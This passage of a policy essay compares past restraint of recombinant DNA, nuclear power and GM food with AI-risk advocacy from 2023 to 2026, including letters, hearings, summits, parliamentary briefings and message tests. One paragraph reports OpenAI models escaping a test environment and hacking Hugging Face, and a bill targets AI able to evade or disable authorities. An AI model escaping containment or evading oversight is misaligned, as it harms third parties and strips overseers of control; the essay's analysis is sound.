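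In 1976 the NIH turned the agreement into guidelines. The strictest laboratories needed airlocks and showers at the exit, and some experiments had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines at first bound only research that the NIH funded (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Other federal agencies then adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Because the NIH funded most of the work, it could punish a breach by withdrawing a grant. Some members of Congress wanted to go further and proposed bills that ranged from licensing laboratories to a total moratorium. Two bills got through committee, but none reached the floor of the House or Senate.

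The strict rules had rested on what experts believed, and they weakened once experience suggested to those experts that the dangers were small. By 1977 specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, lowered the precautions for the strain in 1980 and exempted it in 1981. David Baltimore, who had been at Berg's 1974 meeting, then proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 in 1982 for a looser version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH money.

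People outside the profession had more lasting success in city government. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had written to the Asilomar participants to demand a say for the public, but they never formally discussed the letter. In 1976 Harvard's plans for a new laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave the critics a local target. The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and later extended it. A board of residents studied the question, and in February 1977 the council unanimously allowed the research under local rules. Even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for the rules, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

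By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that these rules helped the biotechnology industry because companies that complied with settled local rules were less exposed to sudden public backlash. This may well explain how companies chose between neighbouring towns, but it is a weaker explanation of why the industry grew around Boston at all, since Harvard and MIT were already there.

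### Opponents who used hearings and courts

Most opponents of nuclear power had no standing among the engineers they wanted to restrain, but the law gave them a right to be heard. A utility needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. According to a 1978 article on the Cato Institute's website, regulators had to hold a formal hearing before construction even if nobody objected, and had to give opponents the chance of another before the reactor started up. Residents and environmental groups could join these hearings as "intervenors", demand documents and cross-examine witnesses.

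Their most important court victory came in 1971, over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. A federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, was not doing enough to comply with a new environmental law. The commission now had to carry out an environmental review of every plant that was running, under construction or waiting for a permit, and a huge backlog built up. Cohen reports in *Innovation and Atomic Energy* that utilities waited an average of 13 months for a construction permit if they applied in 1966, almost 38 if they applied in 1970, and about 27 if they applied in 1973. Waits had started to lengthen before the ruling, but one local group's lawsuit still slowed the whole industry.

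How much of the wider slowdown was the opponents' doing? Critics whose case appears in the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)* blamed intervenors for deliberately wasting time. The evidence gives them only limited support. For the Congressional Budget Office, Ehrlich (1979), in *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, compared the planned and actual dates of reactor projects:

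- Weak demand for electricity and trouble raising money caused the longest delays, over a year on average.
- Safety and environmental questions from the regulator typically added about six months.
- Public participation also added about six months.

Ehrlich estimated that two thirds of all delay would have remained even if Congress had reformed licensing.

Cohen studied licensing cases from 1966 to 1978 and found that procedural tricks mostly failed. The long delays came mainly from safety questions that the regulator's own staff were unsure about. In a doctoral thesis, Cohen (1979) also found that intervenors couldn't force major changes to a plant's design, although some caused delays that raised the plant's cost by up to 10%. So opponents seem to have had the most effect when they raised a problem that the regulator already took seriously.

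Delay then became more expensive for reasons unrelated to the opponents. By 1981 interest rates were at 15–20%, and a delay could cost half a million dollars a day, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1981). Several bills to limit intervenors' rights had failed by then, partly because they did not address the main causes of delay.

In late 1978 the United States had 70 reactors running and 90 under construction, so the hearings had not stopped the industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Regulators had already been changing safety rules for plants with finished designs, which forced expensive rebuilding, and the accident made this problem an order of magnitude worse, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*. When GAO, the congressional audit agency, reviewed the industry's prospects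 in 1989, utility executives complained of strong public opposition, two-step licensing and state agencies that wouldn't let them recover all their costs from customers.

American utilities ordered no reactors between 1979 and the late 2000s. In 1992 Congress endorsed a combined licence, which took away most of opponents' second chance to stop a plant. But the first two reactors built under it, at Vogtle in Georgia, started operating about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Hearings were therefore probably never the main obstacle.

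### Shoppers who moved supermarkets before governments acted

GM food was on sale in Europe before most people objected to it. From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well. But that March the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. That autumn, American soya began to arrive with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers couldn't tell which they were eating. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and others had campaigned against genetic engineering since the 1980s and were ready to use both events in their campaigns.

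Food companies were a good target because a supermarket gained almost nothing from GM soya, could usually replace it, and risked losing customers to a competitor that called itself GM-free. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, took GM ingredients out of its own-brand products in 1998. By mid-1999 most of its larger competitors had promised to do the same, and so had the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé.

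This method doesn't need many campaigners who care intensely, because shoppers only have to agree with them a little. A mild dislike of GM food rarely changes a vote, but it is enough to change what someone buys, since picking up a different packet takes nearly no effort.

Governments followed, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law declared a halt. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Approval needed 62 of the member states' 87 votes, and these five countries held 30, enough to block it. The European Commission had the legal power to approve crops when the member states were deadlocked, but it held back. Green politicians ran the environment ministries of both France and Germany at the time.

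The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay in approving GM crops. By then the EU had its labelling and tracing rules and had started approving crops again. EU farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, on roughly 0.1 million hectares, while American farmers grow GM crops on more than 70 million. Since 2015 each member state has been able to ban planting, and more than half have done so. The restriction has survived mainly where shoppers can see it. European livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soya, and the EU doesn't require a label on the resulting meat, milk and eggs.

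### How often does restraint succeed?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses cases like these to argue against the belief that technology follows an inevitable path. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, GM food, early recombinant DNA research, fracking, human cloning, geoengineering and a lot of medical research. She also thinks that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She concludes only that slowing AI deserves serious consideration and that even a temporary delay can be worthwhile.

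The list is good evidence that restraint is possible, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it includes only technologies that Grace believes somebody slowed. Ten successes in fifteen attempts would be much more encouraging than ten in five hundred, but nobody has counted the attempts. One failed attempt was by English textile workers, who smashed machines in the 1810s but didn't stop them from spreading. The three cases in this section have the same flaw, since they are well documented largely because the efforts had some effect.

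The bias could also run the other way. *Why stopping the development of AGI is hard but doable* quotes Matthijs Maas, who argues that technologies nobody deployed are hard to study, so historians probably miss many decisions to hold back. A weapon that a government dropped during planning leaves few records, and people later assume that it would never have worked. Maas concludes that this should make people slightly more optimistic about restraint. "Slightly" seems right, because the same lack of records makes it hard to know why anyone held back. Laws and disgust might explain why there are no cloned humans, but so might a lack of demand. Even nuclear power, which left plenty of records, is a doubtful example on Grace's list, since Ehrlich found that money and weak demand delayed it more than safety did.

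A bigger problem with applying these cases to AI is that the conditions were different. Berg's group could rely on one public funder that paid for most of the research, whereas private companies pay for most frontier AI. Shoppers got nothing they valued from GM soya, but people generally use AI because it helps them. Hearings help opponents only where the law requires permission in advance, and developers mostly don't need permission to train a model.

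Military value probably makes restraint harder still. Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, quoted in the same forum post, criticise writers who dismiss restraint on the grounds that competition between states all but guarantees that somebody will build any technology with a strong strategic advantage. There are counterexamples to that view. Sweden was capable of building nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but gave up its programme in 1968. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that 188 countries have joined the treaty against biological weapons, in force since 1975, and that no biological attack by one state on another has been documented in that time. But the treaty has no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Grace herself allows that biological weapons may just not be very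 useful. AI is useful to armies and to almost every business, so a country that held back would be giving up much more.

### What the restrictions cost

Restrictions can also kill people. In one of Grace's examples, the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She says the bacterium caused 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. Nobody knows whether a vaccine would have worked, but even a small chance of an effective one would have been very valuable.

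There is evidence that delaying nuclear reactors did both harm and good. Ehrlich noted that the delays kept older coal- and oil-burning plants running longer, and air pollution from such plants kills people every year. But *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that American reactors that spent longer under review for an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, with a 10% longer review associated with about 4% fewer events. The result held up under many statistical controls, though reactors with long reviews may have differed in ways that the data don't capture, and most reportable events are minor. Deciding whether the delays did net harm requires comparing steady deaths from pollution with a small change in the chance of a rare disaster, and people who disagree about that chance will disagree about the answer.

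European shoppers lost little when GM food disappeared from the shelves, but people elsewhere may have been harmed. In 2002 Zambia refused American GM maize during a severe food shortage. Its government had doubts about the maize's safety and worried about losing farm exports to Europe.

Of the three sets of restrictions, those on recombinant DNA seem to have held back research the least. Scientists had argued about the tradeoff from the beginning. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a 1973 meeting at which Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would use up grant money and delay progress against cancer. He suggested that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable for faster research. Watson answered that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the work. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee,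 estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the restrictions set research back by two or three years at most. Fredrickson adds that the rules also got in the way of the experiments that would have shown how large the risks were.

Imperiale and Casadevall say that the fears of 1975 now appear "greatly overstated", but they still count Asilomar as a success. Fredrickson thinks it unfair to judge the conference by the fact that no disaster followed, because nobody there could have known that none would. This seems fair to the people involved, but the two or three years were still lost. Walters thinks the main fault of the 1976 guidelines may have been the lack of a clear procedure for revising them, more than their strictness. The NIH added one in 1978, and most of the loosening came after that.

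## How do warnings reach governments through experts and private briefings?

The biologists who paused their own gene-splicing experiments didn't need support from voters. People who fear catastrophic AI tried a similar approach in 2023, but the experts had to persuade officials to restrain somebody else. This approach still takes few people: well-known signatories for a public letter, witnesses for hearings, specialists inside government offices, and somebody to brief legislators one at a time.

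### Two letters in the spring of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed it. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No leading lab paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk announced his own AI company that summer. But a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law responded to the letter by calling for a summit on very powerful AI.

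The CAIS statement, which proposed no restrictions, followed on 30 May. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which made it harder for officials to treat extinction as a fringe worry. Official language was already changing. Six days earlier, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the same three executives, and their joint account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. In June, Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the CAIS statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

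The vaguer text therefore got further with governments. It's hard to give the signatures all the credit, though, when the private meeting came first.

### What senators heard, and what they ruled out

Two weeks before the CAIS statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee at the first of six hearings on AI oversight. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six hearings, which took place in 2023 and 2024 and included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, grouped short passages of testimony into themes, and looked for assumptions that industry witnesses introduced and senators adopted. Leach found three: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that the American companies building it are advancing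 American values.

Each assumption made some kinds of regulation look unrealistic. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, told the second hearing that some experts wanted a pause but "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Bengio and Russell, who had signed the pause letter, testified that day. Senator Cory Booker and Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, both compared AI to a genie that nobody could put back in the bottle. An IBM executive asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses rather than the technology itself, and the head of a smaller AI company warned against copying China's state-driven approach.

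Leach's evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusions require. The paper presents representative quotations but doesn't count how often each theme came up, so readers can't tell which themes dominated. Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry and puts industry's share at ten of sixteen, but the appendix lists 21 people and classes only eight as purely industry. At least four of the 21 (Altman, Bengio, Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei) had signed the CAIS statement, so people who took extinction seriously were not excluded. Leach dismisses most of the promised benefits as hype, which looks dated by late 2026, but the finding about the pause doesn't depend on that judgment.

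Blumenthal was also willing to consider quite strict rules. Altman had suggested a licensing agency at the first hearing, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework that included licences for the most advanced models. Congress never passed it, but licensing got further than stopping or slowing AI, which the hearings seem to have ruled out early.

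### Bletchley Park

Government action followed that autumn. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government when they trained models above a certain size and to share their safety test results. Two days later 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and, with the EU, signed a declaration that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This was a big change of tone for the British government, whose AI plan in March was titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* and proposed no new law.

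Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body to test frontier models. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release, and Bengio led an international report on the science. But the declaration was not binding, and companies could withdraw from the testing at any time.

### Who paid for the advice

Officials who had never worked on AI needed people to explain it to them, and a few donors paid for many of those people. The largest was Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In October 2023 Politico reported that it had also set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what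 became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Two months later Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, another think tank, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped to draft Biden's executive order on AI.

Critics objected that donors with one particular fear were placing staff in the offices that would write the rules, and that this could draw attention away from more immediate problems such as biased software. Horizon replied that its funders have no part in choosing or placing fellows and that it takes no positions on policy. That is a good answer to the charge that donors give instructions, but a weaker one to the charge that they shape the debate, because donors can do that without instructing anyone, by funding people who are already worried about AI.

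The companies had far more staff of their own. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez repeats another advocate's count that Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists, though most of them presumably spent much of their time on subjects other than AI. A fellow in a senator's office may well have as much influence as several outside lobbyists, which is probably why the fellowships attracted so much attention, rather than the size of the grants.

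### The OpenAI dispute and a shared reputation

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the directors who then lost their seats, Helen Toner of CSET and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The board hadn't cited fear of catastrophe, but many people in Silicon Valley described the episode as a failed coup by people who were afraid of AI.

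Such a story could hurt people who had nothing to do with OpenAI because the field is small and its members share donors and conferences. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how hard it is for the public to tell "AI safety" from effective altruism, and cites a former Biden official's remark that the left in Washington thinks effective altruists "are the devil", while Silicon Valley sees them as allies of the regulators. The dispute can't explain all of this distrust. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about two years before the article, the main complaints about their own community were that it was too insular and relied too much on theoretical arguments. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might suspect something had gone wrong.

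A bad reputation is especially damaging for experts who brief governments privately. The commentator Anton Leicht, whom Transformer also interviewed, thinks expert credibility is one of the AI safety community's strongest assets, and opposes building a popular movement partly because a badly run one could waste it. But experts can also lose their credibility in private, and when they do, they have no outside supporters to fall back on.

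### The reversal of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised. An executive order doesn't need Congress's approval, which is why people worried about catastrophic AI could get one within months of their first warnings, but the next president can undo it just as easily.

Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and public benefits. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. About 60 countries signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national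 security, so the two refusals don't reflect a shared view of the danger.

The British and American AI safety institutes and their international network also dropped the word "safety" from their names. Within days of the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network, which Britain chairs, is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

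In Britain, the institute kept studying dangerous abilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, cites the institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The "security" label may even have protected the institute, because a new government is less likely to close a body that warns it about attacks.

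### One legislator at a time

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a ban on superintelligence, started briefing British legislators in late 2024. It had no contacts in Parliament, so its staff wrote to members cold, explained the risk of extinction in person and asked each one to sign a public statement. ControlAI's backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

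García Martínez, who led the briefings, counts more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of the 140 introductory ones, 126 were with the politicians themselves and the rest with their staff. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce colleagues, and members found it easier to sign next to people they trusted.

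lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. About half of the politicians who hadn't already supported the campaign signed after a meeting, even though staff and members had warned at the start that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

The text they signed opens by citing the Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads who signed the 2023 warning, which shows how a public letter can be used years later in a private meeting. It then distinguishes useful specialised AI from superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security", and calls on Britain to deliver its promised "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't mention a ban, so a member who wanted only mandatory testing could sign it, and the 125 members who did can't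 all be counted as supporters of prohibition.

lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and rates it among the fastest and cheapest, with about three staff working on Parliament. Readers should discount this somewhat, because the authors belong to a community that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. The comparison also counts signatures, which are easy to collect compared with laws. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign for a climate law, which began in 2005, used far more staff, but about 200,000 people wrote to their representatives, and Parliament passed the law three and a half years later.

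Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, by lgonza's count, while ControlAI had about one. At the technology department, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined. ControlAI met with backbenchers instead, partly by choice, but backbenchers don't decide what the government proposes.

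### The British bill to ban superintelligence

The briefings led to action in Parliament. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt, the Labour peer who asked for the debate, opened it by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March a group of members proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

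Alex Sobel, a Labour member who backed the amendment, had argued for a ban in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), with the AI Security Institute as a possible regulator. On 8 September 2026 he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* sets out its main provisions:

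- It defines the banned systems by their ability to seriously damage national security by evading or disabling the authorities.
- It would restrict and monitor work that could lead to such systems.
- Offenders could face large fines or prison.
- The government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The group was large compared with the 93 Westminster signatories of the softer statement, if they were mostly the same people, but small compared with the 650 seats in the Commons alone.

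On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government had already refused to back a ban and was exploring narrower action on national security. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. But the bill has neither the government's support nor government time for debate, and a backbencher's bill very rarely becomes law without them.

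Yet the subject kept gaining attention in Parliament. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the lack of a power to stop dangerous AI as one of ten gaps in British safeguards. The next day Ben Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, led the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, according to Davies's *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (2026). Lake's reasons included a warning from an engineer who had recently left Anthropic.

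On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior members that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles he wants other countries to agree on during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He also created a cabinet committee on AI. The principles are aims for a negotiation, and no developer has to do anything differently yet.

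In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham says he was persuaded by a letter from the AI Security Institute, talks with other leaders, and conversations with the heads of AI labs, some of whom had become worried themselves. He mentions neither ControlAI nor the 70 legislators, but politicians don't always name everyone who influenced them. The committee's report, which had set out similar principles two weeks before, and a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks that month may also have influenced him. Still, his account fits a pattern in which officials and executives with direct access have more influence than a long list of backbenchers.

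### What access is worth after an election

Burnham also credited Sunak with founding the institute. Sunak, a Conservative, had set it up after warnings from experts, and three years later it helped to change a Labour leader's position. By then it had survived Labour's victory in 2024, a new name and another change of prime minister. Experts' access to government clearly had some effect in Britain, even without voters behind it. In the United States, by contrast, a change of president ended the order in a day.

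The institute placed no burden on companies that could have led them to campaign against it, and it supplied information that any government might want. Biden's order put duties on developers, and one party had promised to repeal it. This suggests that people with access to a government can help build things that the next government finds useful, but have trouble protecting a restriction that it dislikes. However, two countries are a very small sample, and Britain's parties were closer on AI to begin with.

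ControlAI has recruited supporters from several parties, which is the obvious way to avoid losing most of them in one election. The Conservative Environment Network, one of lgonza's comparison campaigns, had more than 130 members of Parliament at its peak, all from one party, and only 49 after the 2024 election. About half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters sit in the Lords, so they are likely to keep their seats after the next election. But because they are unelected, they have no constituents who could vote against the government for refusing their requests.

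Voters have played a small part so far. ControlAI's British subscribers sent legislators more than 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated five to ten signatures, far fewer than the briefings produced. If the aim is to inform politicians, meetings are the better use of money. But Labour promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, before the first briefing, and more than two years later the government had broken that promise without any visible loss of support at the polls.

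## Which messages and allies win wider support?

The extinction warning that won over many British politicians does badly with the general public, at least when researchers test it against other worries about AI.

### What the message tests found

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Having to choose stops people from calling everything important, as they tend to do on ordinary rating scales.

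Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, it came fourth.

The ranking is relative, so something had to come last even if every message worked. Three sentences are also a small sample of a theme. One line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real lowered the average for mental health. Participants in the study also didn't have to act on any of the messages. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but mostly thought retraining was their own responsibility, a view that is unlikely to lead to a petition.

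The messages about weapons of mass destruction got middling scores and did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. They did better than messages about extinction, so campaigners who worry about both could lead with weapons and still be talking about catastrophic risk.

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, reported a larger, preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Social Change Lab had said in its funding application on Manifund, a website where donors back projects, that it wanted evidence AI safety campaigners could "use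 immediately". That aim might have made the researchers too quick to conclude that some message works, but it gave them little reason to want the extinction message to fail.

Messages about jobs scored highest in the American study. In the British study, they scored little more than half as much as messages about the environment, but the American study did not test environmental messages. Messages about extinction scored lowest in both studies.

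Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons for this: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these mechanisms for AI. A more mundane explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely, so it gives them little reason to sign anything. The difference matters because new evidence can change how likely people think extinction is, but it probably can't make them more willing to think about death.

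There is some evidence that a real incident persuades more people than warnings from AI executives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that registered their reactions to scripts about AI risk. The July script argued that catastrophe was worth worrying about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a story about OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the future dangers no longer sounded like fearmongering.

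These were small groups, and the researchers rewrote other parts of the script at the same time, so the result can't be attributed to the story alone. But both earlier message tests predate the incident, and their results for messages about extinction may already be out of date. Engagious also found that participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked specific measures much better than "more regulation".

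### An hour instead of a sentence

A longer argument may persuade people when a one-line message doesn't. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 attendees' views before and after the event.

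The average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Estimates moved most among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it.

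This audience was very unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates. About 180 people attended, so if nobody outside the matched group changed their mind, about 16% of the room moved upwards. There was no control group or later survey to check whether the change lasted, and Soares was one of the two people who analysed the results. The event is decent evidence that an hour of argument can move curious newcomers, but almost no evidence about people who would never attend.

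Campaigners can buy some attention, though a video view is a much weaker result than a signature. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI's own YouTube videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million.

### Why legislators respond differently

A message that fails with the public can still persuade legislators, partly because campaigners ask them an easier question. In the American test, people had to choose which of several worries was the best reason to act. A member of Parliament in a briefing can ask questions, and then only has to decide whether one worry is a good enough reason to sign.

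The two groups also have different incentives. Ordinary campaigners face the free-rider problem, while a legislator's signature takes a minute, and colleagues and journalists notice it. Legislators are also used to planning for disasters that will probably not happen this year, such as wars and pandemics, and support from Nobel laureates gives them some protection from ridicule.

A message that convinces one person in fifty won't win a national majority, but one in fifty members of the House of Commons is 13 people, and a single member can introduce a bill. ControlAI could also brief politicians one at a time, which it couldn't do with 50 million voters. Its success rate probably overstates how well the message would work on politicians in general, because those who agree to a meeting about extinction are self-selected, much like the Harvard audience.

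Campaigners can achieve only so much by persuading legislators without also winning over voters. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public ranks an issue low, officials and organised interests mostly decide it. That helps experts with good access, but it helps company lobbyists at least as much. They conclude that campaigners need public pressure and should build it around threats to jobs and children, because some remedies for those harms (testing before release, independent audits, legal liability) would also help against catastrophe. They admit that the effort could easily stall after winning age limits for chatbots.

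### Do extinction stories crowd out other concerns?

Campaigners who want to work with people worried about jobs or bias face an old complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. One experiment included British as well as American participants. Each participant saw five news items about AI as an existential threat, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

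Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them. In the second experiment, however, participants who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. This effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment, which also tested for it. In every condition of that experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

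This is fairly good evidence that individuals don't have a fixed supply of worry. But people who complain about distraction often mean money and committee time, which are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

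*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another part of the complaint, that talk of extinction drives hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. That seems right for 2023, though some companies may still find it useful when people describe their product as immensely powerful.

### A long quarrel between natural allies

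The complaint comes from a dispute that became bitter in 2023, when researchers who study present harms attacked the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes each side's criticisms of the other. Researchers focused on bias, surveillance and workers' rights accuse people focused on extinction of speculating without evidence, drawing on a narrow and privileged group of people, and taking over a conversation that others had started. People focused on extinction answer that their critics dismiss the danger with insults instead of arguments, and that fixing today's algorithms may be futile if that danger is ignored.

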